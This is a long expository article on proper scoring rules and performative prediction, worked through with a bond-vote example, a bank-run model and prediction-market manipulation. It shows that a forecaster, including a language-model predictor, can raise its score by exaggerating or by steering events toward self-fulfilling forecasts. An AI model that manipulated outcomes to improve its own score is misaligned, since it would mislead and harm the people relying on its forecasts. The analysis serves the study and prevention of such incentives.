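# When maximizing a forecast score amounts to having preferences about the world

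## Scoring rules and the assumption that a forecast changes nothing

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast with a number, based on the stated probability and what then happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasting systems, economists use them to pay experts for honest opinions, and developers of language models use one in training. The theory was developed for events such as tomorrow's rain, which no forecast can alter. But many forecasts concern events brought about by people who read forecasts. If a client pays a forecaster by score and the forecast can change what happens, the forecaster seems to have a stake in the event itself. It is not obvious whether that stake amounts to a preference about the world or only a wish to be right.

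### Grading a single forecast

A town is about to vote on a bond measure, a proposal to borrow money for public works, and a forecaster publishes the chance that it will pass. The published number is the report, r. The outcome, x, is 1 if the measure passes and 0 if it fails. The base chance, p, is the probability that the measure would pass if the forecast had no effect, and here it is 0.6. A scoring rule S(r, x) assigns a score to each pair of report and outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard treatment of the subject, defines the score as a reward that the forecaster wants to maximize.

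The standard example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an event with two possible outcomes it is −(r − x)², the squared miss with a minus sign in front. A forecaster who reports 0.6 gets −0.16 if the measure passes and −0.36 if it fails. Before the vote nobody knows which, so the forecaster has to go by the expected score, the average of the two weighted by their chances. If q is the chance that the measure passes, the expected score is q·S(r, 1) + (1 − q)·S(r, 0). With q at 0.6:

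- reporting 0.6 gives 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24
- reporting 0.7 gives 0.6 × (−0.09) + 0.4 × (−0.49) = −0.25

If a forecaster reports r for an event with probability q, the expected Brier score is −(r − q)² − q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when r equals q. Exaggerating by 0.1 therefore lowers the expected score by a hundredth of a point. The second term does not contain r, so the forecaster cannot change it as long as q stays fixed.

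A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected score is highest only when the report equals the forecaster's belief. (In this example, the forecaster believes the true chances.) Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. Suppose the client scores the forecaster by the probability given to whatever happened, which is r if the measure passes and 1 − r if it fails. When the chance is 0.6, an honest report averages 0.52 and a report of 1 averages 0.6, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain. Another rule, which is proper but not strictly proper, gives one point if the side the forecaster called more likely wins. At a chance of 0.6, every report above 0.5 averages the same 0.6, so the forecaster has no reason to lie but gains nothing by being exact. According to *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), there is now a broad consensus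 across disciplines that rules for probability forecasts should be proper.

The other classic rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is ln r if the measure passes and ln(1 − r) if it fails. If the chance of passing is 0.6, the honest report has an expected score of about −0.673 and a report of 0.7 has one of about −0.696. This rule is much harsher than Brier's at the extremes. A forecaster who reports 1 scores negative infinity if the measure fails. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers minimize the negative of this score, the cross-entropy loss, when they train large language models.

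All of this assumes that the forecaster values the score itself. If the score is paid in money and the forecaster dislikes risk, the Brier score is no longer proper, because hedging towards 0.5 narrows the gap between the payments for the two outcomes. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known fix, which is to pay the amount of money whose utility to the forecaster equals the score. It is simpler to treat the score as utility from the start. Gneiting and Raftery note that Bayesian statisticians often call scores utilities.

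### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to a large family, and one theorem describes the whole of it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces its history: the computer scientist John McCarthy characterized proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the general version. In words, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function G, one whose graph never bends downward, and every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex one, whose graph has no straight stretches. For two outcomes, and where G has a slope G′, the formulas are

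S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

The function has a concrete meaning. G(q) is the expected score of an accurate report when the chance is q. For the Brier score in the form used here, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which gives the −0.24 already found at 0.6. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared misses for both outcomes, which doubles every number and alters no comparison.)

Convexity makes honest reporting optimal. Substituting the two formulas into the expected score gives G(r) + G′(r)·(q − r). For any given report r, this is a straight line in q, tangent to the curve of G at q = r. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the expected score can't exceed G(q), which the forecaster gets by reporting q. If the chance is 0.6, the best report is therefore 0.6. A report of 0.7 puts the forecaster on the tangent at 0.7, where G is −0.21 and the slope is 0.4. At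 q = 0.6, that tangent has the value −0.21 − 0.04 = −0.25, the figure from before. The vertical gap between curve and tangent is the expected score lost by misreporting, and for the Brier score it is exactly (r − q)².

Conversely, if a scoring rule is proper, G is convex. Under any scoring rule, the expected score of each report is a straight line in q, and the best attainable expected score at each q is the upper edge of these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, and if the rule is proper, that edge is G.

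Both arguments compare different reports at the same q. Changing the report r changes the tangent, while q, the chance of the measure passing, stays fixed on the horizontal axis. If q changes with r, the proof no longer applies.

### Report, outcome and score in Savage's scheme

Decision theory has terms for this set-up. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) divides a decision into states of the world, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each of the six combinations of act and state has a consequence,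 such as "six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash".

The forecaster's problem fits the same kind of table. The acts are the possible reports, the states are the two ways the vote can go, and the consequence in each cell is a score.

| Report | Measure passes | Measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 |

An outcome in this reference is therefore a state in Savage's sense. The word can be confusing because many later writers use "outcome" for what Savage called a "consequence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out.

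A forecaster who cares only about the score assigns a utility to each cell, which is a pair of a report and an outcome. Of the six pairs above, reporting 0.7 and seeing the measure pass ranks highest, and reporting 0.7 and seeing it fail ranks lowest. To choose a report, the forecaster has to rank the rows, and does so by averaging the utilities in each row, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes.

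The table has "measure passes" as a column heading, which treats the vote as a state and so assumes that the forecaster cannot affect it. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes acts as the aspects of the world that an agent directly controls, and states as contingencies beyond the agent's control.

Savage's scheme does not require that layout. For a cook unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, Savage splits the states into four, so that each also specifies whether a bad egg would spoil it. The same method can handle a forecast that sways the vote. Suppose the only available reports are 0.6 and 0.7. The four states are then that the measure passes after either report, fails after either, passes only after 0.7, or passes only after 0.6. The forecaster still has no control over which state holds, but the result of the vote has moved from the column headings into the cells, where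 it depends partly on the report.

### An explicit condition in 1956

McCarthy saw that the theory needed this assumption and wrote it down. In McCarthy (1981), a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, he recalls the set-up of his 1956 paper. A client pays a weatherman based on the probabilities he stated and the actual weather, and wants a payment rule that leads him to state the probabilities he believes. The client also runs a business whose profit depends on the action taken and on the weather. The weatherman can carry out experiments at his own cost, and the client wants him to choose the ones the client would choose if the client paid for them. McCarthy proposed, in effect, selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather.

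In this arrangement, the forecast guides the client's action, and the action affects the profit but not the weather. McCarthy made it a condition of the theory that the action has no effect on the predicted event, which is easily met for rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this as his fourth assumption: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the client.

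Most later work assumes the condition without stating it. Boeken and colleagues describe it as the usual assumption in the field, and Oesterheld and colleagues say the same of the work before theirs. Gneiting and Raftery build it into their notation. They write the expected score as S(P, Q), with the forecast P and the distribution of the event Q as separate arguments, and define a proper rule by comparing different forecasts under the same Q. Authors who design payments for settings where advice leads to action have had to state the condition explicitly. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which deals with rewarding advisers for advice written in ordinary language, includes a numbered assumption that the adviser's report does not change the distribution of the thing being checked.

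### When the report moves the chance

Unlike a rain forecast, a published forecast about a bond measure may affect the outcome. A forecast of 0.7 might attract donors who like to back a winner, or persuade opponents that they have already lost. Researchers call a forecast performative when it affects the outcome it is about. The induced chance, q, is the probability of the event once the forecast is published. If the forecast has no influence, q equals p.

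Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the simplest model of the effect:

q = a·r + (1 − a)·p

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the forecaster's influence, meaning how far the induced chance moves per unit of change in the report. At a = 0, the report has no effect on the chance and the classical theory holds. At a = 0.5, a report of 0.7 raises the bond measure's chance from 0.6 to 0.65. At a = 1, the chance always equals the report, so every forecast is self-fulfilling.

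The straight line is a simplification, and real audiences can respond in other ways. Chan also considers forecasts that undermine themselves. If a forecaster calls an election nearly certain, the favourite's supporters may stay at home. In this second model, a confident report pulls the chance towards one half. With a base chance of 0.6, a report of 0.9 gives an induced chance of about 0.54.

Influence complicates even the idea of an accurate forecast, because the report can change the chance it is meant to match. A report is usually considered accurate if it equals the chance it induces, which makes it a fixed point. Boeken and colleagues connect this idea to 1954 work by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Herbert Simon, so economists were already studying forecasts that change events when McCarthy assumed that a forecast has no effect on the event. In the linear model, setting q equal to r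 gives (1 − a)(r − p) = 0, so whenever a is below 1 the only accurate report is the base chance, p. The bond forecaster who wants to be accurate should therefore report 0.6, whether or not the report has influence.

Under other response patterns, there may be no accurate forecast, or several. Boeken and colleagues describe a stylized epidemic in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then makes the event impossible, and any other forecast makes it certain, so no forecast is accurate. This happens because the induced chance jumps when the forecast crosses one half. If the induced chance varies continuously with the report, at least one fixed point must exist, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, but there may be several. In their example, a newspaper forecasts whether a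 bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve Oesterheld and colleagues chose, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) concludes that a predictor graded on what happens could, in principle, pick whichever self-fulfilling answer gives it the best grade.

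Even with a single fixed point, the forecaster may not report it. With a = 0.5, reporting 0.7 on the bond measure has an expected Brier score of −0.23, against −0.24 for the accurate 0.6. The scoring rule still ranks pairs of report and outcome as it did at the beginning, but the exaggeration now raises the expected score by 0.01 instead of lowering it by the same amount. It also makes the measure more likely to pass. An observer could describe this forecaster as wanting the measure to pass, or as wanting a good score and influencing the vote to get it. The question is which description is right, and under what conditions a utility written to rank pairs of report and outcome also ranks outcomes.

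## What a score ranks when the forecast cannot change the outcome

In the simplest case, the bond measure passes with its base chance of 0.6, whatever the forecaster publishes. The scoring rule still assigns a number to every pair of report and outcome. But comparing the numbers for a pass with the numbers for a failure doesn't show whether the forecaster wants the measure to pass, because a client can completely change that comparison without changing any forecast.

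### A term that no report reveals

Suppose the client adds to the score an amount h(x) that depends only on how the vote goes. The forecaster now receives S(r, x) + h(x), and the expected total for a report r is

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0) + p·h(1) + (1 − p)·h(0)

The last two terms do not contain r, so they shift the expected total of every report by the same amount. The best report therefore stays the best, and its margin over every other report does not change. The proof assumes only that p does not depend on r, and it holds for any h.

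If h(x) = 5x, the forecaster gets a five-point bonus when the measure passes, which is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 points on average. An honest report of 0.6 has an expected total of −0.24 + 3 = 2.76, and a report of 0.7 has an expected total of −0.25 + 3 = 2.75. Exaggerating still lowers the expected total by 0.01, but the individual cells look very different.

| Report | S if it passes | S if it fails | S + 5x if it passes | S + 5x if it fails |
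|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 4.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 4.84 | −0.36 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 4.91 | −0.49 |

With S alone, a forecaster who has reported 0.5 gets the same score whether the measure passes or fails. With the bonus, every cell for a pass is about five points higher than every cell for a failure. Yet the two forecasters file identical reports at every base chance, and so would a third, scored by S − 5x, who loses five points if the measure passes. A client who had only the reports could not tell the three apart, and so could not conclude from them that the second forecaster wants the measure to pass.

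Gneiting and Raftery note that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if one adds any function of the outcome that has a finite average. Multiplying the rule by a positive number also keeps it strictly proper. The statistician Philip Dawid calls two rules equivalent when these two operations turn one into the other. Adding a function of the outcome adds a straight line to the convex curve G. The curve and its tangents tilt together, so the vertical gaps between them, which are the penalties for misreporting, do not change.

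The client could not determine h(x) even by learning how many points the forecaster would give up, at every possible base chance, to switch from any report to any other. Suppose two rules agree on all of these amounts. For an event that is certain to happen, they then agree on the difference between any two reports in the "passes" column, so within that column they can differ only by a constant. The same holds for the "fails" column. The rules can therefore still differ by one constant for each outcome, which is what the outcome-only term h(x) consists of.

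A bonus of five points is artificial, but clients can add such terms without meaning to. Meteorologists often grade a forecast against a reference, which Gneiting and Raftery say is typically the historical record for the place and season. Suppose the client pays for improvement over a fixed baseline b, so that the forecaster receives S(r, x) − S(b, x). The amount subtracted does not depend on r, so it is an outcome-only term. Now let the baseline be 0.3, because about three in ten such measures have passed before, and let the forecaster believe that this one has a chance of 0.4. The honest report is 0.4 under both schemes. Under the plain Brier score it earns −0.36 if the measure passes and −0.16 if it fails, so failure pays better by 0.2. Measured against the baseline, the same report earns 0.13 if the measure passes and −0.07 if it fails, so passing pays better by 0.2. By switching schemes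 the client has reversed which result favours the forecaster, quite possibly without noticing, and the forecasts look the same as ever. (The usual "skill score" also divides by the baseline's own shortfall. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally makes it improper, but subtraction alone does not.)

### Beliefs and stakes that choices cannot separate

Decision theorists met a closely related problem when they tried to infer people's probabilities from their choices. Savage proved that if a person's choices among acts obey his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities makes those choices maximize expected utility, provided that the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. If utility can depend on the state, other probabilities fit the same choices equally well.

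Consider a forecaster who reports 0.6. Perhaps the forecaster believes 0.6 and values each point of the score equally, whatever happens. Or perhaps the forecaster believes 0.5, and a point is worth 1.2 if the measure passes and 0.8 if it fails. On the second account the expected value of a report is

0.5 × 1.2 × S(r, 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 × S(r, 0) = 0.6·S(r, 1) + 0.4·S(r, 0)

which is the same as on the first. The two accounts agree about every report the forecaster could make.

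An example with two currencies makes the second account less strange. Suppose the client pays in dollars and the forecaster spends yen, and a dollar will buy 150 yen if the measure passes and 100 if it fails. A forecaster who thinks the vote is an even bet, and who wants as many yen as possible, will report 0.6. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Jay Kadane used exchange rates to show that a person's choices among gambles can fit a constant utility for dollars with one set of probabilities, and a constant utility for yen with another. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell which currency the person really values steadily, and so can't tell what the person believes.

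Utilities can vary with the state in two ways that a person's choices do not reveal. One can multiply all the utilities in a state by a positive number and adjust the probabilities to compensate, as in the yen example, or add a constant to all the utilities in a state, which requires no adjustment. Users of scoring rules rule out the multiplier by assuming that the forecaster values a point equally in every state, which lets them read a report of 0.6 as a belief of 0.6. The added constant is h(x) again, and neither this assumption nor Savage's axioms exclude it. The axioms require a better consequence to be better in every state, and adding the same amount to a whole column of the table does not change the order within that column.

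The yen example contains such a constant if the client also pays a flat fee. A fee of one dollar is worth 150 yen if the measure passes and 100 if it fails, so the forecaster gets 50 yen more from the fee if it passes, but still reports 0.6.

Measuring a person's stake in a state requires a different kind of choice, one that affects how likely the state is. The economist Jacques Drèze developed a theory of such choices. How much a person will give up to make a state more likely is evidence of how much better off they expect to be in it. A forecaster who cannot affect the vote never faces such a choice.

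### The ranking that appears once the report is fixed

There is an obvious objection to all this. Before the report goes in, the forecaster compares reports, and outcome-only terms cancel. But after it has gone in, r is just a number, and the forecaster can compare the two scores that are still possible. Under the Brier score the gap between them is

S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = −(r − 1)² + r² = 2r − 1

A forecaster who reported 0.9 will score −0.01 if the measure passes and −0.81 if it fails, a difference of 0.8 in favor of passing. The difference is 0.2 after a report of 0.6 and zero after 0.5. After a report below 0.5, the forecaster scores higher if the measure fails. For every smooth proper rule, the difference equals G′(r), the slope of the convex curve at the report r, as subtracting the two general formulas for a proper rule shows. For the logarithmic score it is ln(r/(1 − r)), which is about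 2.2 at a report of 0.9.

So on election night, the forecaster who said 0.9 has a reason to hope the vote passes. Whether this counts as a preference about the vote depends on what a preference is, and philosophers and economists have defined the term differently.

On the view Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), ranking outcomes one cannot change still counts as having a preference. Jeffrey treats preferences as rankings of propositions, including ones a person has no power to make true, as when a farmer prefers rain to drought. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it might come true, each weighted by its probability given the proposition. One can think of it as the value of learning the news that the proposition is true. Once the forecaster has reported 0.9, "the measure passes" and "the measure fails" can each come true in only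 one relevant way, with scores of −0.01 and −0.81, so passing ranks higher. Jeffrey's ranking also distinguishes a forecaster scored by S from one scored by S + 5x, since after a report of 0.9 the gap between passing and failing is 0.8 for the first and 5.8 for the second.

The rival view ties preference to choice. Savage's theory starts from a person's ranking of acts, and economists who follow Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference treat people's choices as the only sound evidence of their preferences. On the strictest version, a forecaster who cannot affect the vote has no preference about it. But most people who hold the view allow hypothetical choices. Preferring a pass then means that the forecaster would choose one if offered a button that decides the vote. The forecaster who said 0.9 would press "pass", so this version agrees with Jeffrey's view.

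The hypothetical button shows, as Jeffrey's example does not, that the answer depends on when the forecaster gets the button. If it is offered before the report is due, a forecaster paid by the plain Brier score can press "pass" and report 1, or press "fail" and report 0. Both give a perfect score of zero, so this forecaster is indifferent. A forecaster paid by S + 5x presses "pass" and collects five points, and one paid by S − 5x presses "fail". The early button therefore measures only the outcome-only term, while a button offered after the report measures that term plus the gap of 2r − 1 that the forecaster created by reporting.

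Jeffrey seems right that the ranking exists. Someone with money on a horse presumably wants it to win, even when watching from home. But for a forecaster paid by the plain Brier score, the ranking follows from the forecaster's beliefs. An honest forecaster says 0.9 because the measure will probably pass, so the result that pays better is always the one the forecaster expects. Had the evidence pointed the other way, the honest report would have been 0.1 and the gap −0.8. The forecaster doesn't care about the bond measure itself, and the gap affects no decision as long as the forecaster cannot influence the vote.

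### Acting on the outcome by other means

That changes if the forecaster can do something about the vote besides forecasting it. Suppose publication still has no effect on voters, but the forecaster could spend a weekend knocking on doors and raise the measure's chance of passing by d. If the forecaster has already reported 0.9, canvassing raises the expected score by 0.8d. When d is 0.1, the gain is 0.08 points, and the forecaster will canvass if that outweighs the effort.

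The outcome-only term now matters too. With the five-point bonus for a pass, the same weekend is worth 0.58 points. With a five-point bonus for failure instead, the gap after a report of 0.9 is −4.2, and the forecaster would gain by campaigning against a measure they just called very likely to pass. The three forecasters who gave identical reports can now act in three different ways.

A forecaster who knows in advance that they can canvass will plan the report and the canvassing together. Suppose the base chance is 0.6 and canvassing can move it by up to 0.1 in either direction without penalty. Reporting 0.6 and then canvassing for the measure has an expected score of −0.24 + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.22. Reporting 0.7 and then doing the same canvassing has an expected score of −0.21. In general, if the forecaster intends to bring the chance to q, the best report is q and its expected score is G(q).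 Because G is convex, its highest value over any interval is at one of the ends, so the forecaster does best by pushing the chance as far as possible in one direction. With complete control of the vote, the best plan is to report 0 or 1 and make the forecast true. All of these forecasts are honest, and a client who checks only their accuracy will be satisfied with them.

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, worked out this case for people who forecast their own behaviour, and they meant the effect to be useful. Their example is a crowdsourcing company that wants to know when a worker will photograph a certain place tomorrow. The worker expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. The value to the worker of each shift, before any payment for the forecast, depends on the weather:

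| Shift | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The worker declares a probability for each shift, and the company pays a reward of at most 5 under a strictly proper rule. A natural plan is to work by day if it is sunny, work at night if it rains, and toss a coin if it is cloudy. The chance of daytime work is then 0.8, so the worker declares 0.8. But if the day turns out cloudy, the reward is 4.85 for working by day and 1.21 for working at night. The shifts are otherwise equally good in that weather, so the reward for a declaration that was honest when made gives the worker a reason to work by day instead of tossing the coin. A worker who anticipates this plans to work by day in cloudy weather too and declares 0.9, which raises the expected total from 12.92 to 13.33.

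When Oka and colleagues double the maximum forecast reward to 10, the worker's best plan is to forecast daytime work with certainty and then do it whatever the weather. If it rains, the worker gives up a night shift worth 8 for a day shift worth nothing, to collect the 10 for a perfect forecast.

Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a worker who makes their best declaration will always still want to follow the plan behind it once the weather is known. If the rule is not strictly proper, this fails for some worker. The worker's sacrifice can never exceed the maximum reward. They also simulated workers who met conditions they had not planned for. The larger the reward, the fewer actions these workers had declared possible, and the more likely they were to stick to one of those actions. This commitment is worth paying for if a company has to schedule staff or electricity.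 It looks less desirable if the forecast is that a project will be late and the forecaster works on that project.

Prediction markets create the same incentive, even though their traders never file a report. Someone who pays 60 cents for a contract worth a dollar if an event occurs will end up 40 cents ahead if it does and 60 cents behind if it doesn't, just as a forecaster who has filed a report will get one of two known scores depending on the outcome. After buying the contract, the trader therefore gains by making the event more likely.

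*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses a market inside a company on whether a project will finish on time, where the traders are employees who can help or hinder it. Each trader chooses a position and how much effort to put into changing the project's chances. Traders always push for the outcome they bet on. Because there are traders on both sides, much of this effort is wasted offsetting the efforts of others, but the opposing efforts generally don't cancel exactly.

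The reason is that the same push changes different probabilities by different amounts. In the model, a push adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Take two equally cautious traders who think the project has a chance of 0.4 and 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises the optimist's figure by about 0.024 and the pessimist's by only about 0.009. Their positions are equal and opposite, so the optimist has more to gain from pushing and pushes harder. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two such traders, the net push makes success somewhat likelier when the market price is below one half and somewhat less likely when it is above, the opposite of what a lone forecaster paid by the Brier score would bring about. The result depends on a model in which traders ignore their own effect on the price, and a market with a few large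 traders might well behave differently.

Criminal cases in sports betting show how this works outside the models. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of two baseball pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, alleging that they took payments to throw particular pitches slowly or outside the strike zone so that bets on those pitches would win. Prosecutors said that in one instance the bettors lost because a batter swung at a pitch meant to miss the strike zone. A month earlier, the same office had charged a professional basketball player with telling an associate that he would leave a 2023 game early. Bettors bet more than $200,000 that his statistics would be low, and he left after about nine minutes. All three players pleaded not guilty. Another basketball player, Jontay Porter, had pleaded guilty in 2024 to a similar scheme, which he said he had joined to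 escape gambling debts. Most of the bets in these cases belonged to other people, who needed someone able to affect the result. Single pitches and individual statistics suit such schemes because one player largely controls them.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, ask how a client could prevent this. In their examples, a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and a company's market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives no one a reason to act against the client's interests, and they characterize all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition.

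In the bond example, adding a term that depends only on the outcome can remove the incentive for sabotage. Suppose the client wants the measure to pass. Under the plain Brier score, a forecaster who has reported 0.2 gains by working against the measure, because the score for a pass minus the score for a failure is −0.6. If the client adds one point for a pass, this gap becomes 2r, where r is the reported chance of a pass. The gap is then never negative, so no forecaster gains by lowering the measure's chance after reporting. Planning sabotage before reporting doesn't help either, because a forecaster who brings the chance to q and reports it honestly has an expected total of −q(1 − q) + q = q², which rises with q. The same bonus makes no difference to the reports of a forecaster who can't influence the outcome.

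Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned scheme must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as a scheme without this protection. They find a similar cost when the client's interests are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions. In the bond example, each forecaster needs a separate bonus because any of them might be the one who campaigns against the measure. If the measure passes, a client with a hundred forecasters owes a hundred extra points.

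## Why a forecaster with influence prefers predictable outcomes

When readers respond to a forecast, the forecaster can change the vote through the forecast alone. Choosing a report then also means choosing the probability of the outcome, and some probabilities allow a better expected score than others. This is why, in the linear model with a = 0.5, a false report of 0.7 on the bond measure scored better than the accurate 0.6. Splitting the expected score into two parts shows where the gain comes from.

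### Inaccuracy and unpredictability

If the induced chance is q, the average squared miss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the expected Brier score is minus this sum. The first term, (r − q)², is the inaccuracy of the report. The second, q(1 − q), is the unpredictability of the vote, the loss that remains even for a forecaster who reports the exact chance. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a chance of 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the result is certain.

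A forecaster without influence can only reduce inaccuracy, but one with influence can also reduce unpredictability. Reporting 0.7 on the bond measure brings the chance to 0.65, and this inaccuracy lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.0025. But unpredictability falls from 0.24 to 0.2275, which raises the expected score by 0.0125. Overall, the exaggerated report's expected score is 0.01 higher.

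The same motive can lead a forecaster to understate its confidence. In the second model from Chan, confident forecasts pull the chance towards one half. If the base chance is 0.8, the accurate report is about 0.73, which scores −0.195. Reporting 0.68 instead keeps the chance at about 0.76, so the vote is less close and the score rises to −0.188.

Every proper scoring rule splits in this way. In terms of the convex curve G, the expected score is

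G(q) − [G(q) − G(r) − G′(r)·(q − r)]

The part in brackets is the gap between the curve and its tangent. Boeken and colleagues call it the divergence, and they call −G(q) the generalised entropy. For the Brier score, these are inaccuracy and unpredictability. For the logarithmic score, they are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Shannon entropy from information theory. When q is fixed, maximizing the score means minimizing the divergence, but when q depends on r, a forecaster may accept some divergence to get lower entropy.

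Forecasters who can't influence events can still avoid unpredictable ones if they can choose which events to forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes this incentive on platforms that rank people by their average Brier score. A forecaster whose average loss is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should skip every question whose chance lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even when they know the chance exactly. The bond measure, at 0.6, would give them an expected loss of 0.24 and hurt their ranking. A forecaster with influence has another option, which is to make a hard question easier to predict.

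### Why no utility over outcomes fits

If the forecaster always reports accurate probabilities, its expected score depends only on how unpredictable the outcome is. A certain pass or a certain failure scores 0, while an even chance scores −0.25.

No choice of utilities for the two outcomes, u(pass) and u(fail), can produce this ranking. The two certainties are equally good, so the two utilities must be equal. The expected utility of an even chance, ½·u(pass) + ½·u(fail), then has the same value. That would make the even chance exactly as good as either certainty, but this forecaster ranks it below both.

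Every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. The expected score of an accurate report, G(q), is strictly convex in q, whereas expected utility over outcomes is linear in q. Adding a term that depends only on the outcome adds a linear function of q, so the total is still strictly convex.

The forecaster is still rational, because it maximizes the expected value of its score, which is an ordinary utility over pairs of report and outcome. When the outcome is certain, the pair is either "reported 1, passed" or "reported 0, failed". When the chance is even, the pair is instead "reported 0.5, passed" or "reported 0.5, failed", each worth −0.25.

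The forecaster dislikes chance only when the outcome is still unknown at the time of its report. Suppose a coin toss decides the vote. If the forecaster sees the toss before the report is due, it reports 0 or 1 and scores 0, the best possible score. If the toss happens afterwards, its best report is 0.5, which scores −0.25. The measure passes equally often either way, but the forecaster prefers the earlier toss. Economists call this a preference for early resolution of uncertainty, and David Kreps and Evan Porteus gave the standard analysis of it in 1978.

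The preference for predictable outcomes is useful to a client when the forecaster has no influence, because it gives the forecaster a reason to do research. Suppose the forecaster assigns an outcome a probability of 0.6 and can commission a poll that is equally likely to move that probability to 0.8 or 0.4. The expected score is −0.24 without the poll and −0.20 with it, so the forecaster will accept a deduction of up to 0.04 points to get it. McCarthy wanted his weatherman to have a reason to carry out experiments, and the convexity of G gives him one. It also gives a forecaster with influence a reason to steer the vote, because research and steering can both bring the probability closer to 0 or 1 before the forecast is scored.

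### The bank run

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run after the newspaper forecasts r is

q = r − 1.5·(r − 0.1)·(r − 0.6)·(r − 0.9)

The product is zero at the three accurate forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their Brier scores differ, and two inaccurate forecasts score better than all three.

| Report | Chance of a run | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected score |
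|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.007 | 0.074 | −0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | −0.054 |

Among the accurate reports, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the highest expected score, and 0.6 scores much lower. By Proposition 4 in the paper's supplement, if an accurate report (a fixed point) is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of those others has a higher expected score under any strictly proper rule. With two outcomes, the best accurate report is therefore always the lowest or the highest one available.

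The proof uses only the fact that G, which gives the scores of accurate reports, is strictly convex. A strictly convex curve lies below the line segment joining any two of its points. In the bank example, 0.6 is the average of 0.1 and 0.9 with weights of 3/8 and 5/8, so G(0.6) is below the average of G(0.1) and G(0.9) with the same weights. G(0.6) must therefore be less than at least one of G(0.1) and G(0.9).

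Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, which treat the two outcomes alike, the forecaster always prefers the most confident fixed point. The proposition does not imply this for every score. If a score adds a term that depends only on the outcome and favours one of the two, the forecaster may prefer a fixed point of 0.6 to one of 0.1, even though 0.1 is more confident.

A forecaster free to report any number would choose 1 over any accurate report, because reporting 1 makes a run 94.6% likely and gives the best score, −0.054. Moving from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.003 of inaccuracy but removes 0.039 of unpredictability. Exaggerating in the other direction gains less, since the best low report, about 0.03, scores −0.078. The logarithmic score rules out a report of exactly 1, but the best report under it is still about 0.97, which makes a run about 94% likely.

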